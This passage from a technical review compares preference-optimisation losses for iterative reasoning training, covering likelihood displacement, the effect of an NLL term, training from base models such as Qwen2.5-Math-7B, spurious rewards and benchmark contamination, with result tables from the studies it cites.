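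IPO's target is relative to the reference model, so the loser can remain the more likely response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with perfect IPO loss still favours the loser exactly when the reference model favours it by more than 1/(2τ) nats. The loss also constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so both responses can become less likely. In a loop, the finite target applies to one round at a time, because the next round measures the gap from a new reference model.

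The notation varies between papers, so copying a setting from one to another can reverse its effect. Chen, He and colleagues write IPO's target as β/2, so a larger β in their work means a weaker penalty. A larger τ also means a weaker penalty in the work of Su and colleagues. Above, larger values of β and τ always mean a stronger penalty.

### DPO plus NLL, ORPO and SimPO

The other main related losses use the average log-probability per token, a(y), which is log π(y) divided by the number of tokens in y. The table lists the formulas. Of these losses, only IPO has a finite minimum on right-or-wrong pairs.

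| Loss | Formula for one pair | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βg) | yes |
| DPO plus NLL | −log σ(βg) − α × a(w) | yes |
| IPO | (g − 1/(2τ))² | yes |
| ORPO | −a(w) − λ × log σ(log odds(w) − log odds(l)) | no |
| SimPO | −log σ(β × a(w) − β × a(l) − γ) | no |

**DPO plus NLL** is the loss in Iterative RPO. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2 for α, the weight of the NLL term, and used 1. With that setting, β = 0.1 and a winner of 100 tokens, the DPO term initially pushes the winner's log-probability up five times as hard as the NLL term does. The DPO push weakens as the gap between winner and loser grows, and beyond about 22 nats the NLL term provides most of the upward push. Because the NLL term is averaged over tokens, it also acts more strongly on each token of a short winner than of a long one.

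**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) goes further and makes supervised learning the main part of the loss. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed it to work without a reference model or a separate SFT stage. When they fine-tuned the small model OPT-350M on the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, the rejected responses also became more likely, because both kinds are written in a similar style. ORPO therefore uses ordinary SFT on the preferred response and adds a modest penalty for the rejected one.

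The penalty compares the odds of the winner and the loser, where odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)) and P(y) = e^(a(y)) is the typical probability per token. If the winner has a typical probability of 0.8 and the loser 0.7, their odds are 4 and 2.3, which gives a preference term of 0.46. With λ = 0.1, the value that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, this adds only 0.05 to a supervised loss of 0.22. ORPO can start from a base model without a separate SFT stage, but it still does SFT, which makes up most of the loss.

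**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, but it has no supervised term. Its reward is β times the response's average log-probability per token, which is close to the quantity that determines what the model writes. Meng and colleagues chose this reward to remove a mismatch they had found in DPO, where a winner could have the higher implicit reward and still be the less likely response. They average over tokens because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. Without averaging, training would have to inflate the probability of long winners, and in their tests removing it led to longer and worse text.

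The margin γ is the amount by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the winner must lead by 0.25 nats per token to meet the margin, or 25 nats in total for two 100-token responses. The loss continues to fall beyond γ, so γ is not a ceiling, unlike IPO's target.

Removing the reference model saves memory and computation, but it also removes the penalty for drifting from it. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO still stayed fairly close to the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the general robustness of language models. A reasoning loop may lack that variety, since Iterative RPO reused the same 7,500 school problems in every round. DPO and IPO also reset every gap to zero when the reference model changes between rounds, whereas SimPO and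 ORPO measure the policy's own probabilities, so a preference learned in one round still counts in the next.

### How the losses compare in experiments

The original experiments with ORPO, SimPO and IPO did not use reasoning loops. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems, and the other two teams tested their losses on chat and instruction following. The most useful direct comparison comes from Meng and colleagues, who trained Mistral-7B with each loss in two settings. In the first, they put a base model through SFT and then trained it on an existing preference dataset. In the second, they started from the instruct model, sampled five responses per prompt, and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. The second setting resembles the first round of a loop.

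The table gives win rates in percent against versions of GPT-4 on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (with a correction for length) and Arena-Hard.

| Loss | Base + SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | Base + SFT, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
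| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO leads in every column, though its inventors ran the comparison. IPO trails DPO in every column, so its finite target brought no visible benefit here. These results don't settle how the losses would rank on reasoning tasks, because Meng and colleagues generated data only once and tested on chat. In an iterative loop, an unbounded loss can do damage over several rounds, and chat has no answer key that makes one response right and the other wrong.

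*MDPO* (2025) later built a mathematical reasoning method on the SimPO loss. IPO has appeared in other kinds of repeated training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a variant of it because DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the KL penalty. Chen, He and colleagues analyse IPO over many rounds, with experiments on general preference data. They prove that some settings lead to oscillation or collapse, so a bounded loss does not by itself make a training loop stable.

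For reasoning loops, most of the direct evidence is about DPO, with and without the NLL term. Pang and colleagues found the term crucial with Llama-2-70B-Chat. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, saw no benefit from it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their study mainly compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method. They trained on competition-style problems with known answers and updated the model that generated the responses far more often than Pang and colleagues did, in some runs after every training step.

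Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that pairs every right response to a problem with every wrong one and averages the DPO loss over all the pairs. It performed about the same as using one right and one wrong response drawn at random.

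## Why can correct answers become less likely, and does a likelihood term help?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the winner's log-probability rises by 2 nats and the loser's falls by 3, the gap is 5 nats. The gap is the same if the winner's falls by 2 and the loser's falls by 7. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.474 in both cases, but in the second the winner is only about a seventh as likely as before.

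Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the winners while training lowers the loss. It can be harmless, because the model may be moving probability to the same solution in different words, and its accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct responses, including those that never served as winners. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses.

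### How far a winner can rise

Correct responses do not have to become less likely, although some analyses treat the fall as unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises one such argument. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. But this average covers right and wrong responses together, and in a reasoning loop only the right ones become winners. Suppose a model's accuracy on a problem rises from 50% to 73%, and relative probabilities stay the same among the right responses and among the wrong ones. Each right response then gains 0.38 nats and each wrong one loses 0.62, so the overall average is negative even though every winner has become more likely.

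The same arithmetic limits how much the log-probability of correct responses can rise. Even if this model reached 100% accuracy, its correct responses would gain only 0.69 nats on average, because their total probability can at most double. Almost all of a 5-nat gap between winning and losing responses would then have to come from making the losing ones less likely. Training can raise the particular winning responses in its data by more than 0.69 nats, but largely by taking probability from other correct responses.

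### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues trained three models on one prompt at a time, with a single word as the preferred response and another as the rejected one. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". These models had first gone through a short SFT stage, but the results were similar for base models without it and for training with IPO.

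In their explanation, a model scores each possible next token by comparing that token's vector with an internal vector for the text so far. Training moves the internal vector towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's. If the two tokens' vectors are nearly the same, the difference between them may point mostly towards tokens with an unrelated or even opposite meaning.

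The effect also occurs with full-length responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of that probability shifted to compliant responses.

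*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another way correct answers can become less likely, called the squeezing effect. Lowering a token's log-probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose that four tokens are possible at some point in a wrong solution, with probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and that the solution, which is the loser in its pair, contains the 1% token. One large training step that lowers that token's probability changes the four probabilities to 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains nine percentage points, of which less than one comes from the 1% token and the rest from the other two.

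Squeezing helps when the model's most likely next step is correct, but when that step is a habitual mistake, a correct but less common step becomes less likely. The less likely the rejected answer already is, the stronger the effect. This is a reason to expect less squeezing in an iterative loop, where the model has just generated the rejected answers itself, though this protection weakens during each round as training lowers their probability.

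A large fall in a winner's log-probability can come from a few tokens rather than the whole solution. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. The problem also occurs outside DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct responses often gain very little probability under GRPO, and sometimes lose it.

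### Why similar responses make it worse

Let a be the gradient of the winner's log-probability and b the gradient of the loser's. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction a − b, so the two log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to

winner: |a|² − a·b

loser: a·b − |b|²

The gap between the winner's and loser's log-likelihoods grows by |a − b|², which is never negative, where a is the winner's gradient and b is the loser's. But the winner's log-likelihood falls whenever a·b is larger than |a|², which happens when the gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. If a has length 1, b has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the winner's log-likelihood falls by 0.6 and the loser's by 2.4, so the gap still grows by 1.8.

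Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score of much the same form, using the model's internal vectors in place of gradients. They ranked chat pairs by this score and trained on small subsets. The higher a subset's score, the more the likelihood of its winners fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. In the high-scoring pairs, the loser was often longer than the winner.

In mathematics, a right and a wrong solution may share nearly all their text. For example, one response might have "48 + 24 = 72" and another "48 + 24 = 74", and both then say how many clips Natalia sold altogether. The text before the error cancels out of the loss, because the probabilities of identical tokens in identical contexts change by the same amount. After the error, the loss pushes the probability of the closing words up in the right response and down in the wrong one, and these pushes work against each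 other because the contexts are almost identical.

A wide gap is also hard to reach with such pairs. In an example from *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024), the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If that is the only difference, and the reference model rated the two tokens equally, the gap is just 2.8 nats. At β = 0.1 the pair's weight in the gradient is still 0.43, compared with 0.50 at the start, so training continues to weight the pair almost as heavily even though the model already favours the right token.

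Shared wording is only a rough guide to the risk of displacement. In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in their chat data. But chat data may contain few pairs that differ by a single token, so small edit distances could still cause displacement in mathematics.

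Removing pairs of similar responses is one remedy, and in the refusal experiment it worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss. In a reasoning loop, however, it also removes near misses, and Tu and colleagues got their best average score by using near misses as the rejected responses. Any displacement these caused did not outweigh the benefit.

### Losses that protect the winner

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the winner becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give a formula equivalent to

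−log σ(β × [g − λ × max(0, log(π_ref(w)/π(w)))])

where g is the usual gap and λ sets the size of the penalty. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used whole numbers from 5 to 500 for this weight. With λ = 5, the pair with the winner down 2 and the loser down 7 now has a loss of 0.974, while the pair with the winner up 2 and the loser down 3 stays at 0.474.

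Cho and colleagues object that a large enough fall in the loser's probability can still offset the penalty. In this example, the loss returns to 0.474 once the loser's log-probability has fallen by 17 nats, even though the winner's is still down 2. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the loser's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. With an equal mixture, the loser's fall can add at most 0.69 nats to the gap, so widening it further requires raising the winner's probability.

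The NLL term, by contrast, always pushes the winner's likelihood up, whether or not it has fallen. Cho and colleagues warn that at common settings (β = 0.1 and α = 1) this push is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own upward push, and could move the policy far from the reference model. But their calculation uses the winner's total log-probability, while Pang and colleagues divide by the number of tokens, which makes the push a hundred times weaker for a 100-token solution. The same value of α can therefore produce pushes of very different strength in two implementations.

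### Iterative RPO with and without the term

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on the same first-round pairs with and without the NLL term. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with a single response.

| First-round training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the winners | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
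| SFT on the winners, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus NLL | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The likelihood term added 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, and both gains are far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test problems. On MATH, DPO alone left the model's score unchanged, and DPO after SFT reversed all of SFT's gains. On ARC-Challenge, the term added only 2 points.

On GSM8K, the log-probability curves fit the displacement account. Without the NLL term, the winners became less likely during training, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on them. They became more likely when the term was included. The gap between winners and losers kept growing in every case, so tracking only the gap would not have shown that the winners were becoming less likely.

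The MATH curves fit that account less well. DPO alone slightly raised the winners' probability, yet accuracy did not improve, so a fall in that probability can't be the whole reason DPO failed. The model may have needed a stronger push towards correct solutions than DPO gave it, which would also explain why plain SFT did so well on MATH.

SFT on the winners has the opposite problem of making the losers more likely too. Hong and colleagues also found this with dialogue data. In the GSM8K run, the losers' log-probability rose almost as fast as the winners' and stayed close to it, even though the training data contained no losers. Of the methods Pang and colleagues plotted for GSM8K, only DPO plus NLL made the winners more likely and the losers less likely.

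### Experiments in which the term did not help

In 2025, RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* tested the NLL term in an iterative loop that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.9 to 46.2 with the term and to 47.0 without it.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
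| Before | 23.3 | 65.4 | 47.5 | 9.9 | 23.4 | 33.9 |
| DPO plus NLL | 30.0 | 74.4 | 62.5 | 26.1 | 37.9 | 46.2 |
| DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |

The difference of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. The versions with and without the term tie on two benchmarks. The version with the term leads by one problem on AIME and trails by 12 on MATH-500, where the choice of problems alone gives each score an uncertainty of about 2 points. RLHFlow's conclusion that the term brings no benefit is fair, but these scores don't show that it does harm.

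Lanchantin and colleagues also saw no benefit from the likelihood term with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They suggest this is because the log-probabilities of the preferred responses hardly fell in their runs, so the term had little to correct.

The most informative experiment had opposite results in two versions that used the same model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained Gemma-1.1-7B-it, an instruct model, to solve problems with the help of Python code. One version had a long SFT warm-up of three passes through about 510,000 solutions, followed by three rounds of DPO. The other had only 100 steps of SFT, followed by a single round of DPO.

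| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Long SFT warm-up | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| then DPO, three rounds | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| then DPO plus NLL | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| Short SFT warm-up | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| then DPO, one round | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| then DPO plus NLL, one round | 61.0 | 30.1 |

The likelihood term raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points after the short warm-up but lowered it by about 2 points after the long one, even though it made winners more likely. In the third round after the long warm-up, the winners' average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it. The researchers think the term narrowed the range of solutions the model wrote, which left less varied data for later rounds. With the term, the best model came from the second round instead of the third.

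### What could explain the difference

The best-supported explanation is the model's starting skill at the task. The Gemma experiment varied this directly, although the number of rounds differed too. The explanation also fits the other results. Before training, Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 12.5% of MATH, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 65.4% of MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 47.4%. It fits less well with Pang and colleagues' finding that SFT on the winners did not fix DPO. Perhaps a model learns less from its own solutions than Gemma learned from half a million solutions written by another model, but nobody has tested that.

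Model family alone can't explain the mixed results, because the likelihood term helped one Llama model and not another, and both helped and hurt Gemma. β doesn't explain much either, because Pang and colleagues, Lanchantin and colleagues and the Gemma team all used 0.1.

The learning rate probably plays some part. In the Gemma experiments, DPO destroyed the model's reasoning within a few steps at 0.000001, but improved it at 0.0000004 or less. Pang and colleagues used 0.0000007, which is between the two. Lanchantin and colleagues trained stably at 0.000001, but they had also changed an optimiser setting to damp its updates, so their rate isn't directly comparable. Rerunning DPO alone on the pairs from Iterative RPO at a lower rate would show whether the NLL term was making up for steps that were too large.

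Fresh pairs may also reduce the need for the likelihood term. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled from an updated model at least every 100 steps in the runs where they tested the term, while Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps on one set of pairs. But neither team tested the term under both schedules. The Gemma loop worked without the term even though its pairs were renewed only once per round, so very frequent updates can't be essential for leaving it out.

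The likelihood term may have helped most on GSM8K because Pang and colleagues included human solutions among the winners there. They had none for ARC-Challenge, where the term helped least. The model would seldom write the human solutions itself, so it might need the term to learn from them. This explanation is a guess, because the two datasets differ in many other ways and no one has repeated the GSM8K comparison without the human solutions.

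### Whether a loop with the term is free of SFT

A loop with an NLL term has no separate SFT stage, but it still does SFT on the winners in every round. DPO and SFT partly overlap, because DPO's upward push on the winner has the same direction as the NLL term's, though DPO always pushes against a loser as well.

What "without SFT" means also depends on who wrote the winning responses. If the model wrote all of them, the supervised part of the loss adds no outside demonstrations, and the loop is free of SFT in the sense that nobody had to supply worked solutions. Iterative RPO on GSM8K doesn't meet even this definition, because it trains on human-written solutions in every round.

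Only runs without the likelihood term can show that preference training works with no supervised loss at all. Online-DPO-R1 trained a base model this way and raised its score from 33.9 to 47.0. Lanchantin and colleagues did the same with an instruct model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 47.4% to 58.7% when they updated the sampling model after every step.

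## Can training start from a base model?

An instruct model doesn't need another supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage before iterative preference optimisation. In the first round of Iterative RPO, Pang and colleagues got 73.1% on GSM8K with or without the extra stage. But their starting model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, had already been through SFT at Meta.

The base version of Llama 2 might have done as well as the chat version, but nobody ran the loop on it. Pang and colleagues cite Meta's figure of 56.8% on GSM8K for the 70-billion-parameter base model with eight worked examples in the prompt, slightly above the chat model's 55.6% with a plain instruction. So the base model already had much the same skill at these problems. The main evidence on base models comes from two 2025 studies of a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

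### Online-DPO-R1

After DeepSeek trained a base model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) built Online-DPO-R1 to test whether simpler methods would also work. They took problems from the MATH training set and from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems. In each round, the model wrote several responses to every problem, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The scores came from fixed rules rather than a learned reward model.

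RLHFlow also ran the loop after an SFT warm-up, with MATH problems only, and with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) in place of DPO. RAFT runs SFT on the best responses and discards the rest, much like STaR. The table shows RLHFlow's reported percentages of problems solved.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 65.4 | 47.5 | 9.9 | 23.4 | 33.9 |
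| DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| DPO, MATH problems only | 26.7 | 72.2 | 57.5 | 26.8 | 37.2 | 44.1 |
| RAFT | 20.0 | 77.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| SFT warm-up only | 20.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| SFT warm-up, then DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

DPO alone raised the average by 13.1 points, more than the 10.5 points from the SFT warm-up alone. This model could therefore start the training loop without any SFT. Combining the two gave the best result, beating DPO alone by 4.8 points. Three quarters of that advantage comes from MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The combined model solved one more AIME problem than DPO alone and the same number of AMC problems. (The repository's introduction gives the combined model's average as 50.0, but the model's five scores average 51.8.)

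The comparison doesn't show why the warm-up helps. The warm-up may give DPO a better model to sample from, or it may simply teach the model some mathematics. If the warm-up solutions came from a stronger model, the second explanation would be quite plausible.

RAFT provides evidence missing from Iterative RPO, where Pang and colleagues compared their method with only one round of STaR. RAFT repeats SFT on the model's own best responses over several rounds, and it gained 10.5 points, 80% of what DPO gained. DPO's lead also depends on very few problems. It solved two more than RAFT on AIME and three more out of 40 on AMC, and the two methods scored within a point of each other on the three larger tests. For this model, also training on the rejected responses may have added little.

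### DPO-VP

Tu and colleagues started from the same base model but used only 8,000 problems, from the three hardest of MATH's five levels. They called the result DPO-VP, for "verifiable pairs", because each pair contains one right and one wrong response, judged against the answer key. After six rounds, the average score on the same five benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2.

Progress almost stopped after the third round, so the sampling temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.0 for rounds four and five, and to 1.2 after that. The later rounds were also run at a fixed temperature for comparison.

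| Temperature | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.7 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Rising | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

The first three rounds accounted for 12.5 of the 16.2 points. Raising the temperature had added about two points by the end, a modest effect given that solving four more AMC problems would raise the average by the same amount. The reported score comes from round six, the best of the seven. Because these scores are on the test benchmarks themselves, choosing that round probably inflates the result slightly.

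Tu and colleagues suggest that the rising temperature also explains why DPO-VP beat Online-DPO-R1, which averaged 47.0. That gap is smaller than the difference between the two teams' AMC scores for the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which were 37.5% and 47.5%. Differences of a point or two between their trained models therefore mean very little.

The loop required little compute. All six rounds took about a day on four A800 graphics processors, with two to two and a half hours of sampling and one hour of training per round. Pang and colleagues used 64 processors for training alone, though their model was ten times as large.

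To compare this with SFT, Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LIMO and s1, two small sets of carefully chosen long solutions. The resulting models averaged 38.0 and 42.0, well below DPO-VP's 48.2, even though they could generate up to 32,000 tokens per response and DPO-VP only 2,000. Tu and colleagues think such small sets may help a 7-billion-parameter model less than the 32-billion-parameter models originally trained on them.

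A much larger SFT stage did no better on average. The official instruct version of the same model, trained on 2.5 million SFT examples and then with reinforcement learning, averaged 47.5. It led DPO-VP by 8.4 points on MATH-500, so the two models have quite different strengths despite their similar averages.

### Training the reward model in the same loop

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, and updated a process reward model together with the policy. In each round, the current policy answered the MATH training problems, and DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, marked the steps as right or wrong. They trained the reward model on those marks, then used it to select the pairs for the next round of DPO.

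The policy's average score on four benchmarks rose from 56.7 before training to 62.7, 64.0 and 65.8 after the three successive rounds. The reward model's score on ProcessBench, which tests locating the first wrong step, also rose, from 73.6 to 80.0 out of 100.

Each round required about 7,500 judgements from a far larger model, so the smaller model was not improving by itself. The experiment has no control with a fixed reward model, so it doesn't show that updating the reward model helped the policy. One round with only the answer key gave 63.0, about the same as the first round here, but nobody continued that version for two more rounds. More than half of the improvement after the first round came from Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions.

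### The same recipe on Llama

Before preference training, Tu and colleagues checked whether each base model could produce step-by-step solutions in the required format. The Qwen2.5 models needed only one sentence in the prompt, asking them to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model of similar size from Meta, needed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to learn the format, so its preference training began after an SFT warm-up.

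They then ran one round of DPO with each of their four rules for choosing pairs. The table gives the average over four benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 62.2 to 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.0 | 53.7 to 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 25.4 | 25.4 to 26.5 |

The Llama model barely improved under any of the rules. A shortage of preference pairs probably isn't the reason, because at least one of the model's eight attempts was right on 48% of the MATH-500 problems, and the training problems come from the same source. The Llama family isn't unsuited to preference training either, since Lanchantin and colleagues clearly improved the instruct version of the same model with it.

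Low initial skill is a more likely cause. After its warm-up, the Llama model solved 21.6% of MATH-500, compared with 64.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2-70B-Chat also started low on MATH, and DPO did not improve its score until Pang and colleagues added the NLL term. Tu and colleagues used DPO without this term and stopped after one round, so training that favoured correct solutions more strongly might have helped their Llama model too.

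Whether SFT helps a model like Qwen2.5 seems to depend mostly on who wrote the solutions used for training. When Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and MATH solutions that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a step-by-step format, the models scored lower than they had with the prompt alone. They blame the quality of the original solutions. Another result supports this explanation: after training on solutions written by DeepSeek-V3 itself, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 62.5, up from 56.7 and about as good as after one round of DPO.

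### Is Qwen2.5 really a base model?

A base model normally has to learn that a question calls for an answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested this by giving several base models questions with and without a template, which is fixed wording that marks out the question and tells the model to answer it. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more questions with a suitable template. Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every question.

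The most likely explanation is that Qwen2.5's pretraining text contained many questions followed by worked answers. Pretraining and SFT both teach a model to predict the next token, so pretraining on such text has much the same effect as SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model because its developers ran no separate supervised stage, but it may already have most of the benefits of one. A loop that works on it might fail on a model whose pretraining text contained fewer worked answers.

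This history also makes the starting score hard to measure. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 base models. Training can then raise the score just by teaching the model to handle the template. In their reinforcement learning experiments, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement on MATH-500 only brought it up to the score it had before training with greedy decoding and no template.

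Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt. The two DPO studies do fairly well by this standard. The untrained model scored 64.8% and 65.4% on MATH-500 in these studies, far above the lowest published figures, and training still added 10 and 11.4 points.

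### Gains from random rewards

Doubts about Qwen results grew after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and deliberately useless rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 under their prompt. They obtained these gains:

| Response that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
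| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random choice, half of all responses | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly changed little or got worse with random or wrong rewards.

The revised version of the paper attributes the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. In Wu and colleagues' example, the limit is 20%. While a token's probability stays within 20% of its old value, random rewards push it up and down equally on average. If it drifts further, the average push is back towards the old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can drift past the limit in either direction, but one at 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1. Any average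 push on it is therefore upwards. Over many updates, the model becomes even more likely to write what it already tends to write.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a habit of solving problems by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Shao and colleagues found code in 65% of its responses before training and in over 90% afterwards. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it.

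Writing code more often can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would lift overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, about 8 of the 21 points. Shao and colleagues present code as one example of a habit that training can amplify. Learning to deal with the prompt may be another.

DPO has no clipping, so this mechanism doesn't apply directly to preference loops. Labels also matter in DPO, since Tu and colleagues found that accuracy after a round of it on Qwen2.5-7B fell as they reversed more of the preferences. Even so, a large gain on a Qwen model may come from behaviour learned in pretraining, as Shao and colleagues warn, so new methods also need testing on other model families.

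### Memorised test problems

Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining, which is known as contamination. Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly from the partial text. It completed none of the problems in a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the model's release.

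If memorisation explained the gains from DPO, they should be largest on the benchmarks the model has memorised most. The next table lists Wu and colleagues' completion rates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B alongside the gains in the two DPO studies.

| Benchmark | Problems completed from 60% of the text | Gain, Online-DPO-R1 | Gain, DPO-VP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 42.2% | 15.0 | 30.0 |
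| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 21.0 | 19.9 |
| OlympiadBench | not tested | 14.5 | 11.3 |

Contamination can't explain all of the improvement. The model gained about 20 points on Minerva Math in both studies, though it had memorised almost none of that benchmark, and about half as much on MATH-500, over half of which it had memorised. Some of the Minerva gain may come from better formatting, since the starting scores were only 9.9% and 15.4%, compared with 20.6% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

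DPO-VP also improved on two sets of coding tasks, from 40.9% to 50.6% on HumanEval and from 5.1% to 17.3% on LiveCodeBench, while its reading comprehension score hardly changed. Memorised mathematics answers can't explain the coding gains. The starting score of 5.1% again suggests that formatting was part of the problem. The best check for memorisation would be to test the model on mathematics problems written after its release, such as AIME 2025, but neither DPO study reports such results.

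Wu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can improve a base model on problems it could not have memorised. They wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions at random, then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions at a time, with a reward that rose as the answer got closer to the true value. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and collapsed with reversed ones. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no gain. This base model can therefore learn from correct rewards on problems it has never seen.

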